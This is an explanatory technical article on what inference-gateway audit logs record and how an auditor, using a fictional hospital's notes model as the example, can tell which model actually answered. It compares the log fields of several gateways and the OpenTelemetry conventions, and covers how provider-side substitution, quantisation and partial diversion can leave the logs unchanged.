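# Inference gateways and audit logs for AI models: recording what a model did and verifying which model answered

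## Gateways, model names and weights

An inference gateway is a server that sits between an organisation's applications and the AI models they use. It forwards each request to a model, returns the answer and records the exchange in a log. Organisations run gateways for reasons such as keeping provider passwords in one place, spreading traffic over several machines and charging departments for what they use. The log is also useful to auditors, because it can show who sent what to a model and what came back. It also includes a model name, but this is usually a label that somebody typed into a configuration file, so it does not prove which model answered.

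The models here are large language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They differ mainly in their weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. A checkpoint is one fixed version of those weights, stored as a set of files. A program called an inference server loads the files into the memory of a graphics processor and computes answers with them. The application never accesses the weights directly. It sends text and a model name to an endpoint, a network address for calling a model, and receives text and a model name back. Only the configuration of the machines in between connects the name to the weights, and two or three companies may control those machines.

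Suppose a hospital group uses a language model to draft clinical notes. Its safety committee has approved one open-weight model, M, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. The committee keeps a digest of M's checkpoint. A digest is a short value that a hash function computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the digest. The hospital's applications request the model under the name "notes-v1". The hospital runs M on its own servers, and when those are full, the gateway sends the overflow to an outside provider under the same name. The gateway logs 10,000 requests a day. An auditor picks one day and asks whether M answered all of that day's requests.

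### The path of one request

When a doctor finishes a consultation, the notes application sends a request containing a list of messages, the model name notes-v1 and perhaps a few settings. The first message is often a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer or provider places before the user's text.

The gateway looks up the name. In LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, the operator keeps a list of entries that each pair a name with a destination. LiteLLM's *YAML configuration* calls the name the "user-facing name". It is an alias, so the operator can point it at another checkpoint or provider without any change to the application. The hospital would have two entries called notes-v1, one for its own server and one for the provider. It could rank them with the `order` value described in LiteLLM's *Proxy*, a page on load balancing. The gateway tries the entry with order 1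 first, then the entry with order 2 if the first fails or returns a "too many requests" error.

Entries under the same name can lead to different models. An example in that load-balancing documentation puts an OpenAI model and a Google Gemini model under a single name. The configuration file may also omit some entries, so an auditor who reads only the file could miss them. If the operator lets LiteLLM store models in its database, an administrator can add another notes-v1 entry through the web interface, and the gateway will split traffic between it and the entries in the file.

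Most of the hospital's requests go to its own inference server. Suppose this server runs vLLM, a widely used open-source program. Whoever starts it sets `--model`, the name or location of the checkpoint, and can separately set `--served-model-name`, the name the server uses for the model. According to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, the model field of each response holds the first served name, or the `--model` value if the operator set no served name. So the hospital's server puts "notes-v1" on every response, whichever checkpoint it has loaded.

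Before it uses the weights, the server applies a chat template, which turns the list of messages into one string with markers between the speakers. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The server converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

An overflow request takes a longer route, because the upstream (whatever the gateway forwards a request to) may itself be a router. OpenRouter, for example, is a marketplace where many companies serve the same open-weight models. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the default method compares those companies on price, speed and reliability, gives each a share of the traffic, and picks one at random for each request, weighted by those shares. The shares can change within minutes. A caller can restrict the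 choice to named companies or switch off fallbacks, but a hospital that sends only a model name gets whichever company OpenRouter picks. That company runs another inference server, with its own checkpoint files and settings.

The meaning of the model name returned with an answer depends on the service. Zairi (2026), in *Responses API returning deployment name instead of model name*, reported that a single deployment on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, returned "gpt-5-2025-08-07" through one programming interface and "gpt-5-01", the customer's own name for the deployment, through another. A Microsoft moderator replied that this was by design, since the operator can upgrade a deployment to a newer model without changing the application. For its model router, however, which selects a model to suit each prompt, Microsoft documents the same field as the name of the underlying model selected.

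### Who can observe what

The application's operator has the messages the application sent and the text it got back. Some services also return the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed eleven services in March 2025 and found that seven offered token probabilities in some form. These are useful evidence about the model, but like the text, they come from the service whose claim is in doubt.

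The gateway's operator can also see which credential made the call, when it was made, which entry the gateway selected, what the gateway sent upstream and what came back. The request sent upstream can differ from the one the gateway received. LiteLLM, for example, lets the operator attach a temperature or a prompt template to an individual entry. The operator knows nothing about the upstream except its address and what it sends back. A marketplace operator knows which company took the request, but not necessarily what that company loaded; OpenRouter's list of precision levels includes "unknown".

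Whoever runs the inference server is best placed to know about the weights. That person can inspect the files, the start-up options and the final string that the chat template produced. But the server may keep no record of individual requests. In vLLM, request logging is off by default, and logging the answers requires a second option as well. With default settings, then, the gateway's operator has a record of the requests, but only the server's operator can inspect the weights. At the hospital, these operators may be two teams in one building who can share information, but for the overflow they are separate companies.

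vLLM can narrow the gap a little. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* lists options with which a caller can ask for the templated prompt, the numerical identifiers of the tokens and a weight-version label. The first two let a gateway store exactly what the model read and wrote. The weight version is still a label that the server supplies.

### The record question and the identity question

The auditor's request contains two questions that call for different evidence.

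An auditor can use a well-kept gateway log to find out what was asked and answered, by whom and when. According to Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for LLM APIs*, the company's gateway can log token counts, a model name and, if the operator turns this on, prompts and answers, with an identifier that links each answer to its request. Records can go missing or someone can alter them, but these are familiar problems in record-keeping.

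Identifying the model behind an answer means establishing which weights produced it, at which precision and with which settings. The log contains little evidence of this beyond names. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) states that nothing in an ordinary exchange with a model provider "proves that the advertised model produced the answer". OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for software logs, describes a similar limit in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The field for the provider's name holds the logging software's best knowledge and may differ from the actual provider.

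If the gateway stored the entry it selected for each request, the log helps with the identity question by letting the auditor separate the 10,000 requests into those answered by the hospital's own servers and those sent to an outside provider. The hospital can examine its own machines to check the first group, but for the second it depends on the provider's word, on tests or on some form of proof.

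Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, give a compact way to write down what may be happening outside. Let $P$ be the distribution of answers from the named model and $R$ that of some cheaper model. An endpoint that answers a fraction $\epsilon$ of requests with the cheaper model has the distribution

$$Q_\epsilon = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon R.$$

An honest endpoint has $\epsilon = 0$, complete model substitution means $\epsilon = 1$, and anything in between is partial substitution. Suppose 2,000 of the day's requests overflowed to the provider, which used a smaller model for a tenth of them. Then $\epsilon$ is 0.1 at the provider, and a model other than M answered 200 of the 10,000 requests, or 2%. All 10,000 log records could still carry the name notes-v1. The auditor asked about these particular requests, but the formula describes an endpoint's behaviour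 over many requests, so evidence that $\epsilon$ is small would not show which answers were M's.

### Levels of identity

The question "Did M answer?" is still ambiguous, because two servers can both run M and differ in ways that change the answers. An audit has to state the level at which the servers must match.

| Level | What a match means for notes-v1 | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The response carried the expected name | The weights and everything else |
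| Checkpoint | The server loaded the files whose digest is on file, and no adapter | The precision in memory; the settings |
| Precision | The server also held those weights at the approved precision | The settings |
| Serving settings | The server also used the approved template, system prompt and sampling settings | The random draw of tokens; small numerical differences between machines |

A fine-tuned adapter is a small extra file of weights trained to change a model's behaviour without altering the original checkpoint. vLLM's `--lora-modules` option loads adapters alongside the base model. With an adapter loaded, M's own files would still pass a digest check, but the answers would come from a combination of model and adapter that the committee never approved.

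Precision is a separate level because of quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Most language models use 16 bits per weight, according to OpenRouter, and providers can go down to 8 or 4. This shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to 70 or 35, so the provider can serve it with less hardware. It also rounds every weight, which slightly changes the outputs. If somebody quantised M in advance, the saved files have a new digest and fail at the checkpoint level, but if the server rounds the weights as it loads them, the files on disk still match. With vLLM's `--dtype auto` setting, for instance, a checkpoint stored at 32 bits runs at 16.

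Settings can change a model's output even when every weight is identical. For example, the server divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If the only two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. If a request doesn't specify a temperature, the server supplies one, which vLLM takes by default from a configuration file that the model's developer published with the checkpoint. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers vary the temperature, the penalties for repeated words, the default system prompt and the server software, usually without documenting it. The study sorted 36 endpoints that sold two open-weight models through OpenRouter, and set ten apart because these used roughly 4-bit weights, documented a system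 prompt of their own or ignored the temperature the caller asked for.

Researchers disagree about which of these differences count as substitution. Cai and colleagues take the strictest view. They call a provider honest only if $P_{spec}(y|x)$, the probability that the specified model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, equals $P_{actual}(y|x)$, the same probability at the endpoint, for every prompt. They count 8-bit copies and fine-tuned variants of the named model as substitutes. *API-TAIL* treats a provider as honest if some configuration in a set $C$ of legitimate configurations could have produced the answers, and it includes 8-bit weights among its ordinary honest endpoints. Zhang and colleagues look for a different base model. They exclude changes of temperature or decoding because, they argue, these earn a provider nothing extra when it bills by the token.

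Cai and colleagues would therefore class an endpoint that serves M at 8 bits as a substitute, while *API-TAIL* would class it as honest. A customer in a billing dispute may only need to know whether a cheaper model replaced the one on the invoice. The hospital has more reason to be strict, since its committee presumably approved M after testing it in one configuration, and Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation and fine-tuning can affect safety or introduce bias. But an auditor who demanded identical output distributions would probably reject most outside providers, including many that did load the right model. When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of providers that offered the same model, their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs, and they traced the differences to quantisation and to the low-level code that runs on the processors.

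The digest in the hospital's files identifies the checkpoint, but not the precision at which a server holds it in memory, the system prompt or the sampling settings. Before the auditor can judge the overflow, the committee has to decide whether M at 8 bits is still the model it approved, and which prompts and settings it will accept.

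## Reading a gateway log field by field

Suppose a doctor at the hospital finished a consultation at 10:42, while the hospital's own servers were full, so the gateway sent the request to the outside provider. The table below shows the gateway's record. The record is fictional, but most of its fields follow LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification*. The response size and the separate field for the returned model name appear in Kong's *AI Gateway audit log reference* but not in LiteLLM's specification.

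| Field | Value | Who supplied the value |
|---|---|---|
| Record ID | 7f3c-91 | Gateway |
| Start and end time | 10:42:07.31 and 10:42:13.87 | Gateway's clock |
| Time to first token | 0.62 seconds | Gateway's clock |
| Response size | 2,914 bytes | Gateway's count |
| Credential | notes-app | Gateway's list of keys |
| End user | dr-0417 | Caller |
| Requested model | notes-v1 | Caller |
| Temperature | 0.2 | Caller |
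| Messages | The application's instructions and the doctor's text | Caller |
| Selected entry | overflow-1 | Gateway's configuration |
| Upstream address | api.provider.example | Gateway's configuration |
| Model name sent upstream | lab/m | Gateway's configuration |
| Answer | The draft note | Upstream |
| Returned model | lab/m | Upstream |
| Response ID | chatcmpl-52d0 | Upstream |
| Token counts | 1,840 in, 412 out | Upstream |
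| Cost | $0.0015 | Gateway's price list, applied to the upstream's token counts |

The model's name appears three times. The application sent "notes-v1", an administrator typed the first "lab/m" into the gateway's configuration, and the provider returned the second "lab/m". All three could supply a name without inspecting any weights.

### What the caller supplied

The application writes the requested model name, so that field is good evidence of which model it asked for. The credential is better evidence of who sent the request. According to LiteLLM, the gateway copies the key's alias, team and owner from its own record of the key that authenticated the request, so a caller could appear under another department's name only by using that department's key.

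The end-user field is weaker evidence. An older version of LiteLLM's source code reads it from the `user` value in the request body, so "dr-0417" is whatever the notes application put there. An auditor who needs to know which doctor made the request should compare the field with the application's login records.

The messages also come from the caller, but Kong logs them as its gateway sent them to the provider. Before sending, the gateway can compress a prompt, insert passages from a document database or remove personal information, and it logs these operations in separate fields. For each piece of personal information the gateway removes, it logs both the original text and the replacement. A hospital that used this feature to keep patients' names from the provider would still have the names in its own log.

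Sometimes the caller also decides whether a record exists. Cloudflare's gateway logs requests by default, but according to Cloudflare's *Logging*, an application can add one header to a request to leave out the prompt and answer, or another to leave out the whole log entry. These headers affect only the logs stored in the gateway, not those exported through Cloudflare's separate Logpush service. According to an earlier copy of LiteLLM's documentation, the operator can remove message text from the logs, but a caller can send a header to restore it for one request. An auditor may therefore be unable to tell from the operator's settings alone which text the log contains.

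### What the gateway configured and measured

The selected entry and the upstream address distinguish the hospital's own answers from the provider's. The gateway used these values to forward the request, so if the record is genuine, they show where the request went.

The model name in this part of a record can be ambiguous. LiteLLM defines its `model` field as "Model name sent in request", which could mean the request the gateway received or the one it forwarded. The two names differ when the request uses an alias such as notes-v1. LiteLLM also logs the ID of the deployment it used, the upstream's base address and a `model_group`. Sending one test request through each entry and checking the records is the simplest way to find out which name each field holds.

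The cost may look like separate evidence about the model, but the gateway calculates it. If the hospital's price list gives M a price of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, the record's cost is

$$\frac{1{,}840 \times 0.50 + 412 \times 1.50}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.0015.$$

LiteLLM takes its prices from an entry for a deployment or a model. If the provider answered with a smaller model under M's name and reported the same token counts, the gateway would record the same cost.

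Times and sizes are the only values the gateway measures itself. In the example, the provider took 5.94 seconds after the first token to send the rest of the answer, a rate of about 69 tokens per second. A much faster answer might come from a smaller model, faster hardware or a less busy server, so speed is weak evidence of which model answered.

Even the measured fields need checking against the documentation. LiteLLM's `response_time` is the total response time for an ordinary request, but the time to the first token for a streamed request, where the answer arrives in pieces. Azure API Management, Microsoft's gateway, has a column called `IsStreamCompletion`, which Microsoft describes as indicating that the request set stream mode to false, the opposite of what a reader would expect from the name. An auditor who compared speeds without checking these definitions could mistake a difference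 in streaming for a difference between models.

A missing latency can also mean that no model generated an answer to the request. When Kong's gateway returns a cached answer, it omits the model's latency and the time per token, and records a cache status of "Hit". The auditor then has to find the earlier request that produced the answer. A semantic cache matches prompts by meaning, so the earlier prompt may have been worded differently.

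### What the upstream returned

The provider supplied the answer, the returned model name, the response ID and the token counts. A matching name is weak evidence that M answered, because the operator of an inference server can choose the name it returns. A different name is worth investigating, although it may be another alias for the same model, as in the Azure case that Zairi reported.

Token counts can come from the provider or the gateway. *llm emit token metric policy* explains that Microsoft's gateway takes the counts for its token metrics from the usage section of the provider's response where available, but estimates them for streamed requests. An auditor checking an invoice should find out which method produced each count, since comparing the provider's invoice with the provider's own counts tests very little.

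### How five gateways differ

Gasket, a gateway that writes its audit logs to the search database OpenSearch, keeps one of the simplest records. According to Gasket's *Audit*, every record contains the user, the key, the model name from the request, the backend's address, the times and the token counts. Azure splits similar information between two tables, which the auditor has to join using a shared correlation ID. One table covers language models. The other, described in Microsoft's *ApiManagementGatewayLogs*, covers all traffic through the gateway and includes the backend's address.

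| | Kong | Cloudflare | Microsoft (Azure) | LiteLLM | Gasket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested model | `request_model` | One model field | `ModelName` and `DeploymentName` | `model` and `model_group` | `model` |
| Returned model | `response_model` | No separate field | No separate field | No separate field | No separate field |
| Upstream address | Provider name | Provider name | `BackendUrl`, in the general table | `api_base` | `backend` |
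| Prompt and answer text | Fields for both | Stored by default; the caller can switch it off | Only if the operator turns it on | Fields for both; the operator can remove the text | Only if the operator turns it on |
| Token counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Configuration version | ID of the policy, no version | None listed | `ApiRevision`, in the general table | ID of the deployment, no version | None listed |

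Kong's log is the only one of the five with separate fields for the requested and returned model names. Gasket, LiteLLM and Azure's language-model table all define their model field in terms of the request. With any of these three, an auditor could find "notes-v1" or "lab/m" in all 2,000 overflow records and still not know what name the provider returned.

The returned name may still be in the stored response. Gasket's full-content option keeps the complete response body, and Azure's general table has a column for the backend's response body. OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference for the company's chat interface, defines a response body that includes a `model` field. A hospital that stores no response bodies, to protect patients' privacy, may therefore lose the returned name too. It can avoid this if its gateway can copy the name into a separate field before discarding the text.

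The number of log entries may also differ from the number of requests. With message logging on, Microsoft's gateway logs each request and its response as separate entries, so the hospital's 10,000 requests would produce at least 20,000 entries. The gateway also splits any message larger than 32 kilobytes into numbered pieces. Neither a request nor a response can exceed 2 megabytes, and the operator sets a size in bytes for each when turning on logging. An auditor should put the pieces back in order before concluding that the gateway cut off a prompt or the application sent a short one.

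Logs can also have gaps for ordinary technical reasons. According to LiteLLM's documentation, its standard record can be missing from intermediate events in a streamed answer and from any event where the software fails to build it. Kong lets the operator set a log level that determines which entries the gateway captures. The auditor should therefore compare the number of records with the applications' own request counts before treating it as the number of requests.

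Few of these logs identify the configuration in force at the time of the request. In the example, "overflow-1" names an entry that an administrator could have edited since then. The record contains the address used and the model name sent upstream, so the auditor knows what those two settings were. For other settings, such as a prompt template attached to the entry, the auditor needs a history of configuration changes.

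### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The basic unit in OpenTelemetry's conventions is a span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a set of named attributes. Three of the attributes in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* concern the identity of the model:

- `gen_ai.request.model` is the name of the model that the caller requested. Logging software has to record it if it is available.
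- `gen_ai.response.model` is the name of the model that produced the answer. The conventions recommend this attribute but don't require it.
- `gen_ai.provider.name` is the provider's name, as far as the logging software knows it. The conventions require it.

For a vendor's model, the second attribute must contain "the exact name of the model actually used". The instruction includes no way to check that name, and logging software on the caller's side normally has only the name in the response.

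The provider's name is required partly so that readers know which provider's attributes to expect in the rest of the record. For the same reason, it can differ from the name of the company that received the request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* requires the value "openai" for calls made with an OpenAI client. Many other services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so developers often call them with OpenAI's library. OpenTelemetry's older *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* gives the example of a developer using that library to call Mistral, a different AI company. The logging software would still record "openai". If the hospital's notes application uses the same library, its spans may name OpenAI as the provider for all 10,000 requests, though none went to OpenAI.

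The server address can correct this mistake. The conventions recommend recording the address of the server behind any intermediary, if it is available. An application that calls a gateway usually has only the gateway's address, while the gateway has the provider's, so the hospital should collect spans from both. If the provider is a marketplace such as OpenRouter, even the gateway's span identifies only the marketplace, not the company that ran the model.

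The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry (2026) set up a separate repository for them in May 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the repository still marked them as in development and that the project had made no official release of them by 21 August. Under the rules published before the move, existing logging software was to keep using its old version of the conventions by default and switch only when an operator set an option. An auditor may therefore find `gen_ai.system`, the former name of the provider attribute, in one application's records and `gen_ai.provider.name` in another's. Recording prompts and answers is optional in the newer version, and logging software can filter or shorten them.

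### What is missing from the log

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists dozens of attributes, including the temperature and the number of tokens read from a cache, but none for a weight digest or precision. The fields that the five gateways document for a model's answer don't include these either. The table lists six things that a gateway log normally lacks.

| Missing item | Who could record it | Nearest thing in a gateway log |
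|---|---|---|
| Weight digest | The operator of the inference server, from the files | The returned model name |
| Precision | The operator of the inference server, from the files and start-up options | Nothing, unless the model name includes it |
| Adapter | The operator of the inference server | A more specific model name, if the server returns one |
| Inference software version | The operator of the inference server | Usually nothing |
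| Random seed | The inference server | The seed that the caller sent, if any |
| Hidden system prompt | Whoever adds it upstream | The reported number of input tokens |

A gateway can't obtain these by itself because it only exchanges messages with the upstream. Two servers with different weights can return identical responses, with the same text, model name and token counts. The gateway could log a digest if the provider sent one, but the provider could attach M's digest to answers from another model.

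The gap is easier to close for the hospital's own servers, because the team that runs them can record the digest, the start-up options and the software version each time a server starts. An auditor can then match a gateway record to the server's record by address and time. For the overflow, only the provider can create such a record.

The random seed is a starting value for the random numbers a server uses when it draws tokens. OpenTelemetry's conventions call for recording a seed only if the request includes one. If the notes application doesn't send a seed, the server draws its own random numbers and the gateway has no seed to log. The missing seed matters mainly to someone who wants to run the request again.

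A hidden system prompt may raise the token count that the provider reports. M's developer published the model's chat template and its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose the auditor applies both to the logged messages and gets 1,790 tokens, while the provider reported 1,840. The extra 50 could come from instructions the provider added, from a different template, or from a different model with its own tokeniser. A matching count is less informative, since the provider may leave its own instructions out of the number it reports.

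### What the provider's identifiers add

Some providers return more than a bare model name, most commonly a dated name. In OpenTelemetry's example values, a caller requests "gpt-4" and the response contains "gpt-4-0613". The dated name identifies a particular release, so an auditor can sort the records by time and see when an alias began to point to a newer one. The dated name is still the provider's own statement, and it doesn't include the precision or the settings. A name such as "lab/m" is even less specific, because M's developer might replace the files published under it.

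OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` is a short string that, according to OpenAI, represents the backend configuration the model runs with. A caller who repeats a request with the same seed can compare fingerprints to see whether OpenAI has made a change that might affect the result. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and optional, but OpenTelemetry's conventions for OpenAI still recommended recording it in April 2026, so a log may have a fingerprint column that is partly or completely empty.

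The fingerprint was already unreliable two years earlier. In February 2024 a developer reported on OpenAI's forum, in *No system fingerprints for GPT-4-0613*, that this model returned no fingerprint, although two others did. Some other providers use the same field. Glama's *System Fingerprint*, a third-party guide whose example comes from xAI's Grok 4, describes a fingerprint in every response. An operator can send a test request to check whether a model returns a fingerprint, but a missing one does not indicate that another model was substituted.

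Where fingerprints exist, their main use is to date a change. If the string was the same all morning and different after noon, the auditor knows which records to compare and what to ask the provider. A changed string doesn't necessarily mean that the weights are different. Glama's guide lists server settings, infrastructure and system updates as possible causes, along with changes to the model's parameters. A customer also can't tell from the string which checkpoint was running. A dishonest provider handling the hospital's overflow could even invent a fingerprint and return it with every answer.

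The `service_tier` field in an OpenAI response gives the processing mode actually used, which may not be the mode requested. A mismatch can be harmless. For example, a caller who requests "fast" gets back "priority" because OpenAI treats these as two names for one mode. An automatic check that flagged every mismatch would flag all of these requests.

The response ID may be the most useful identifier for the auditor, even though it contains no information about the model. The hospital can give the provider "chatcmpl-52d0" and ask which machine handled that request, and which checkpoint and precision it was using. This works only if the provider kept its own record and is willing to share it. Without the ID, the provider would have to find the request by its time and credential, which several requests may share. LiteLLM's record has one `id` field, which its specification describes only as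 a unique identifier, so the hospital should check that its gateway stores the provider's ID as well as its own.

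## How a log stays consistent while another model answers

In the 10:42 record, the name the gateway sent upstream matches the name the provider returned, but the record could look the same if another model had written the draft note. The table lists seven ways the hospital's log could mislead the auditor. It assumes a gateway that stores the returned name in a separate field, as Kong's does. The requested name is notes-v1 in every record. "lab/m-mini" is a smaller, cheaper model from M's developer.

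| What happened | Name sent upstream | Returned name | Field that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway rule chose another model | lab/m-mini | lab/m-mini | Selected entry; both names |
| The hospital's own server loaded other weights | notes-v1 | notes-v1 | None |
| An application called a model directly | No record | No record | None |
| A reseller answered with a smaller model | lab/m | lab/m | None; speed may be a hint |
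| The provider's router or safety system chose another of its models | lab/m | lab/m-mini, if the provider reports it | Returned name |
| The provider ran M at 4 bits or with an adapter | lab/m | lab/m | None; token counts may be a hint |
| The provider diverted a tenth of the requests | lab/m | lab/m | None in any single record |

### Inside the hospital

A substitution by the hospital's own gateway is the easiest to find. Zuplo, which sells a gateway, describes a spending limit that can cause one. When an application reaches its limit, the gateway can either return an error or switch to a cheaper model. If the gateway switched the notes application to lab/m-mini at 4 p.m., doctors would still get draft notes, but the selected entry and the name sent upstream would both change at that time. A gateway that logs only the requested name would still record notes-v1, and the upstream address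 wouldn't show the switch if one provider served both models.

An application can also allow the switch in its request. OpenRouter accepts a list of models and can rank all their endpoints together by price or speed, so the model that answers may depend on which is cheapest or fastest at that moment. The auditor then needs the full request to know which models the application allowed, and the returned name to know which one supposedly answered.

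A change of weights on the hospital's own server is harder to spot. Suppose an engineer restarts the server with a fine-tuned test checkpoint and leaves the served name as notes-v1. The gateway still records the same names, addresses and prices. The answers might become longer or faster, but their length and speed also vary from one consultation to the next. The useful evidence is in the server's start-up options and the files it loaded.

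Some calls may never reach the gateway. For example, a script that summarises discharge letters might call a provider directly, using an old key that a developer left in it. M could have answered all 10,000 logged requests while another model answered 300 that bypassed the gateway. A tamper-evident log would still pass every check, because nobody altered or deleted a record.

### At the provider

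The company that receives the overflow may buy its answers from another company, and either of them could use a smaller model. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that replaces a Llama model of 405 billion weights with one of 70 billion to save on hardware. They add that when the requested version is busy, a provider might send traffic to a less busy variant, perhaps one fine-tuned on different data. The hospital's log would contain "lab/m" in either case.

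A provider may also switch models openly and report the switch in its response. Some of Anthropic's Claude models have safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that can stop a request or an answer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a customer can set a `fallbacks` option so that another Claude model answers a request that the classifiers have stopped. The response's main `model` field then names the model that produced the answer, and a list called `usage.iterations` has an entry for each attempt. If Claude Fable 5 declines and Claude Opus 4.8 answers, a gateway that stores the returned name will record "claude-opus-4-8".

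The returned model name is less reliable when the answer arrives as a stream. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through, Opus 4.8 continues from the text already sent. The first event in the stream has already named Fable 5, so a gateway that copies the name from that event would log the wrong model for the rest of the answer. The list of attempts, which arrives at the end of the stream, contains the correct information.

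Anthropic also keeps a record of the switch for about an hour, and during that time it usually sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model if they include the `fallbacks` option. These answers contain no fallback marker, because no model declined the request. Counting the markers would therefore underestimate how many answers came from Opus 4.8, so an auditor should count the names and attempts instead.

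If the customer's software makes the retry itself, the gateway should receive two separate requests. The first returns a refusal with the status code 200, which normally means success, so a dashboard that counts only error codes would not include it.

Quantising a model usually leaves its name unchanged. In a guide to cheap inference, OpenRouter warns that its lowest-priced endpoint for a model is sometimes quantised, and that if answer quality drops as a result, "nothing in your logs tells you why". It also reports that some heavily quantised endpoints matched full-precision competitors in its own benchmarks. A customer can restrict requests to 16-bit endpoints, but the filter relies on the precision listed for each endpoint, which is a label like the model name.

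Token counts may hint at which model answered. In *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, collectgarbage compared endpoints for GLM 5.2, which its developer released at 8 bits. Endpoints from third parties that had reduced the model to 4 bits used 6% more tokens per problem, and some answers ran on until they reached the token limit. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which its developer trained for 4-bit use, behaved much more consistently across providers. For the hospital, a 6% increase would raise an average answer from 412 tokens to about 437. That increase would be hard to interpret because the overflow comes from the busiest hours, when doctors may be writing different kinds of notes.

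An adapter can be just as hard to see, since the server's operator chooses the name it loads under. Settings can also differ from those in the record. According to OpenRouter, its default routing can send a request to a provider that doesn't support one of the parameters, and the provider will ignore that parameter. The temperature of 0.2 in the hospital's record is therefore only the value the application requested. Setting `require_parameters` to true excludes providers that don't support all the request's parameters.

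### When only some requests go elsewhere

Partial substitution can occur with any of these changes, and it makes spot checks less useful. If an endpoint diverts a fraction $\epsilon$ of requests independently, the chance that a random sample of $n$ requests contains no diverted ones is

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

A sample of 20 requests would miss all the diverted ones about 12% of the time if $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and about 85% of the time if $\epsilon$ is 0.008. Both figures assume that the auditor can recognise a diverted request in the sample, which the log alone may not allow.

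Diverted requests can also cluster. A router that keeps each conversation on the same server could send all of one doctor's morning requests to the wrong model and leave another doctor unaffected. Twenty requests from one conversation would then provide little more information than one. The auditor should sample from many conversations and times of day.

### Why matching records can be one claim repeated

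The hospital may have a gateway log that contains "lab/m", a dashboard that shows 2,000 calls to lab/m, and a provider's invoice for 2,000 calls to lab/m. All three may repeat a name that an administrator once typed into the gateway's configuration, in which case they are not independent evidence that M answered.

The gateway sends a model name to the provider with each request. The provider's software can copy that name into the response and the billing system. The gateway then stores the returned name, and the dashboard counts the stored names. None of these steps requires inspecting the weights, so the response, the billing record and the gateway's log can all agree even after the provider has loaded a different model.

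Suppose each of the three records has a 10% chance of naming M when another model answered. If the records were independent, all three would be wrong in 0.1% of those cases. If two of them copy the first, all three are wrong in 10%. And if the provider's software simply repeats the requested name, the first record is almost always wrong after a substitution, so it is very weak evidence of which model answered.

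The auditor can find out which records are copies by asking whether a value would change if somebody replaced the weights and edited nothing else. The hospital can try this by loading a different model under the name notes-v1 on a test server, sending some requests through the gateway and comparing the resulting records with normal ones. Any field that keeps its usual value does not help identify the weights.

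An invoice can sometimes reveal a switch that a gateway failed to log. When a Claude model falls back to another, for example, Anthropic charges for each billable attempt at the rates of the model that ran it. But the invoice's accuracy still depends on the provider's honesty, because a provider that wanted to hide a substitution could bill every call under M's name.

### Comparisons that use independent measurements

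The hospital can get better evidence by comparing the log with measurements that don't depend on the model's name.

| Comparison | What it can catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Memory used by the weights, against M's expected size | A model of another size, or M at another precision, on the hospital's servers | Other weights of the same size; most adapters; anything at the provider |
| The firewall's connection records, against the gateway's upstream addresses | Direct calls to outside models; gateway traffic to an unexpected address | Anything behind the provider's address |
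| The inference server's request count, against the gateway's records | Direct calls to the hospital's own servers | Which weights answered |
| The provider's invoice, against logged calls | Direct calls charged to the hospital's account; switches that the provider bills separately | A substitution billed under M's name |

For the memory check, suppose M has 70 billion weights and occupies 140 gigabytes. A model with 8 billion weights at the same precision would occupy only about 16 gigabytes, so an auditor who found 16 gigabytes of weights on a server named notes-v1 would know something was wrong. But a fine-tuned copy of M would also occupy 140 gigabytes and pass the check.

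The auditor should look for the amount of memory taken up by the weights themselves, which vLLM reports in its start-up messages, rather than the total memory in use. Inference servers such as vLLM typically reserve most of a graphics processor's memory when they start and use what the weights don't need for working data, so even a small model can appear to fill the memory.

Firewall records show which machines connected to which addresses and how much data they exchanged, even when the contents are encrypted. Only the gateway should connect to the provider. If the server that runs the discharge-letter script also connects to the provider, it is probably making direct calls. The number of connections won't match the number of requests, because one connection can carry many. The firewall also can't detect calls from a laptop on a home network.

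For the hospital's own servers, the auditor can compare counts. If the gateway recorded 8,000 requests to them and the servers counted 8,450, up to 450 may have bypassed the gateway. Health checks and retries could also account for some of the difference, so the auditor needs to know what each counter includes.

The hospital can extend the search to outside providers by checking their invoices. Suppose the 2,000 overflow requests averaged 1,840 input tokens, a total of 3.68 million, and the provider charged for 4.2 million. The extra 520,000 tokens would cover about 280 more requests of average length. Zuplo points out that a provider's invoice doesn't show which team or application spent the money. The hospital could narrow the search by giving each application its own provider key.

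Token totals can also differ for innocent reasons. In an example response from Anthropic, Fable 5's declined attempt has 535 input tokens and the fallback model's successful attempt has 412, but the main token count includes only the successful attempt. In some categories, Anthropic charges for a declined attempt even if it produced no output. A gateway that stores only the main count could then record fewer tokens than appear on the invoice. The auditor should also check that both totals cover the same 24 hours, since the provider may use a different time zone.

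These comparisons can find calls that the gateway missed and some errors on the hospital's own servers. They would not detect an unreported model substitution at the provider, because none of them covers the provider's machines.

### Disclosed routing

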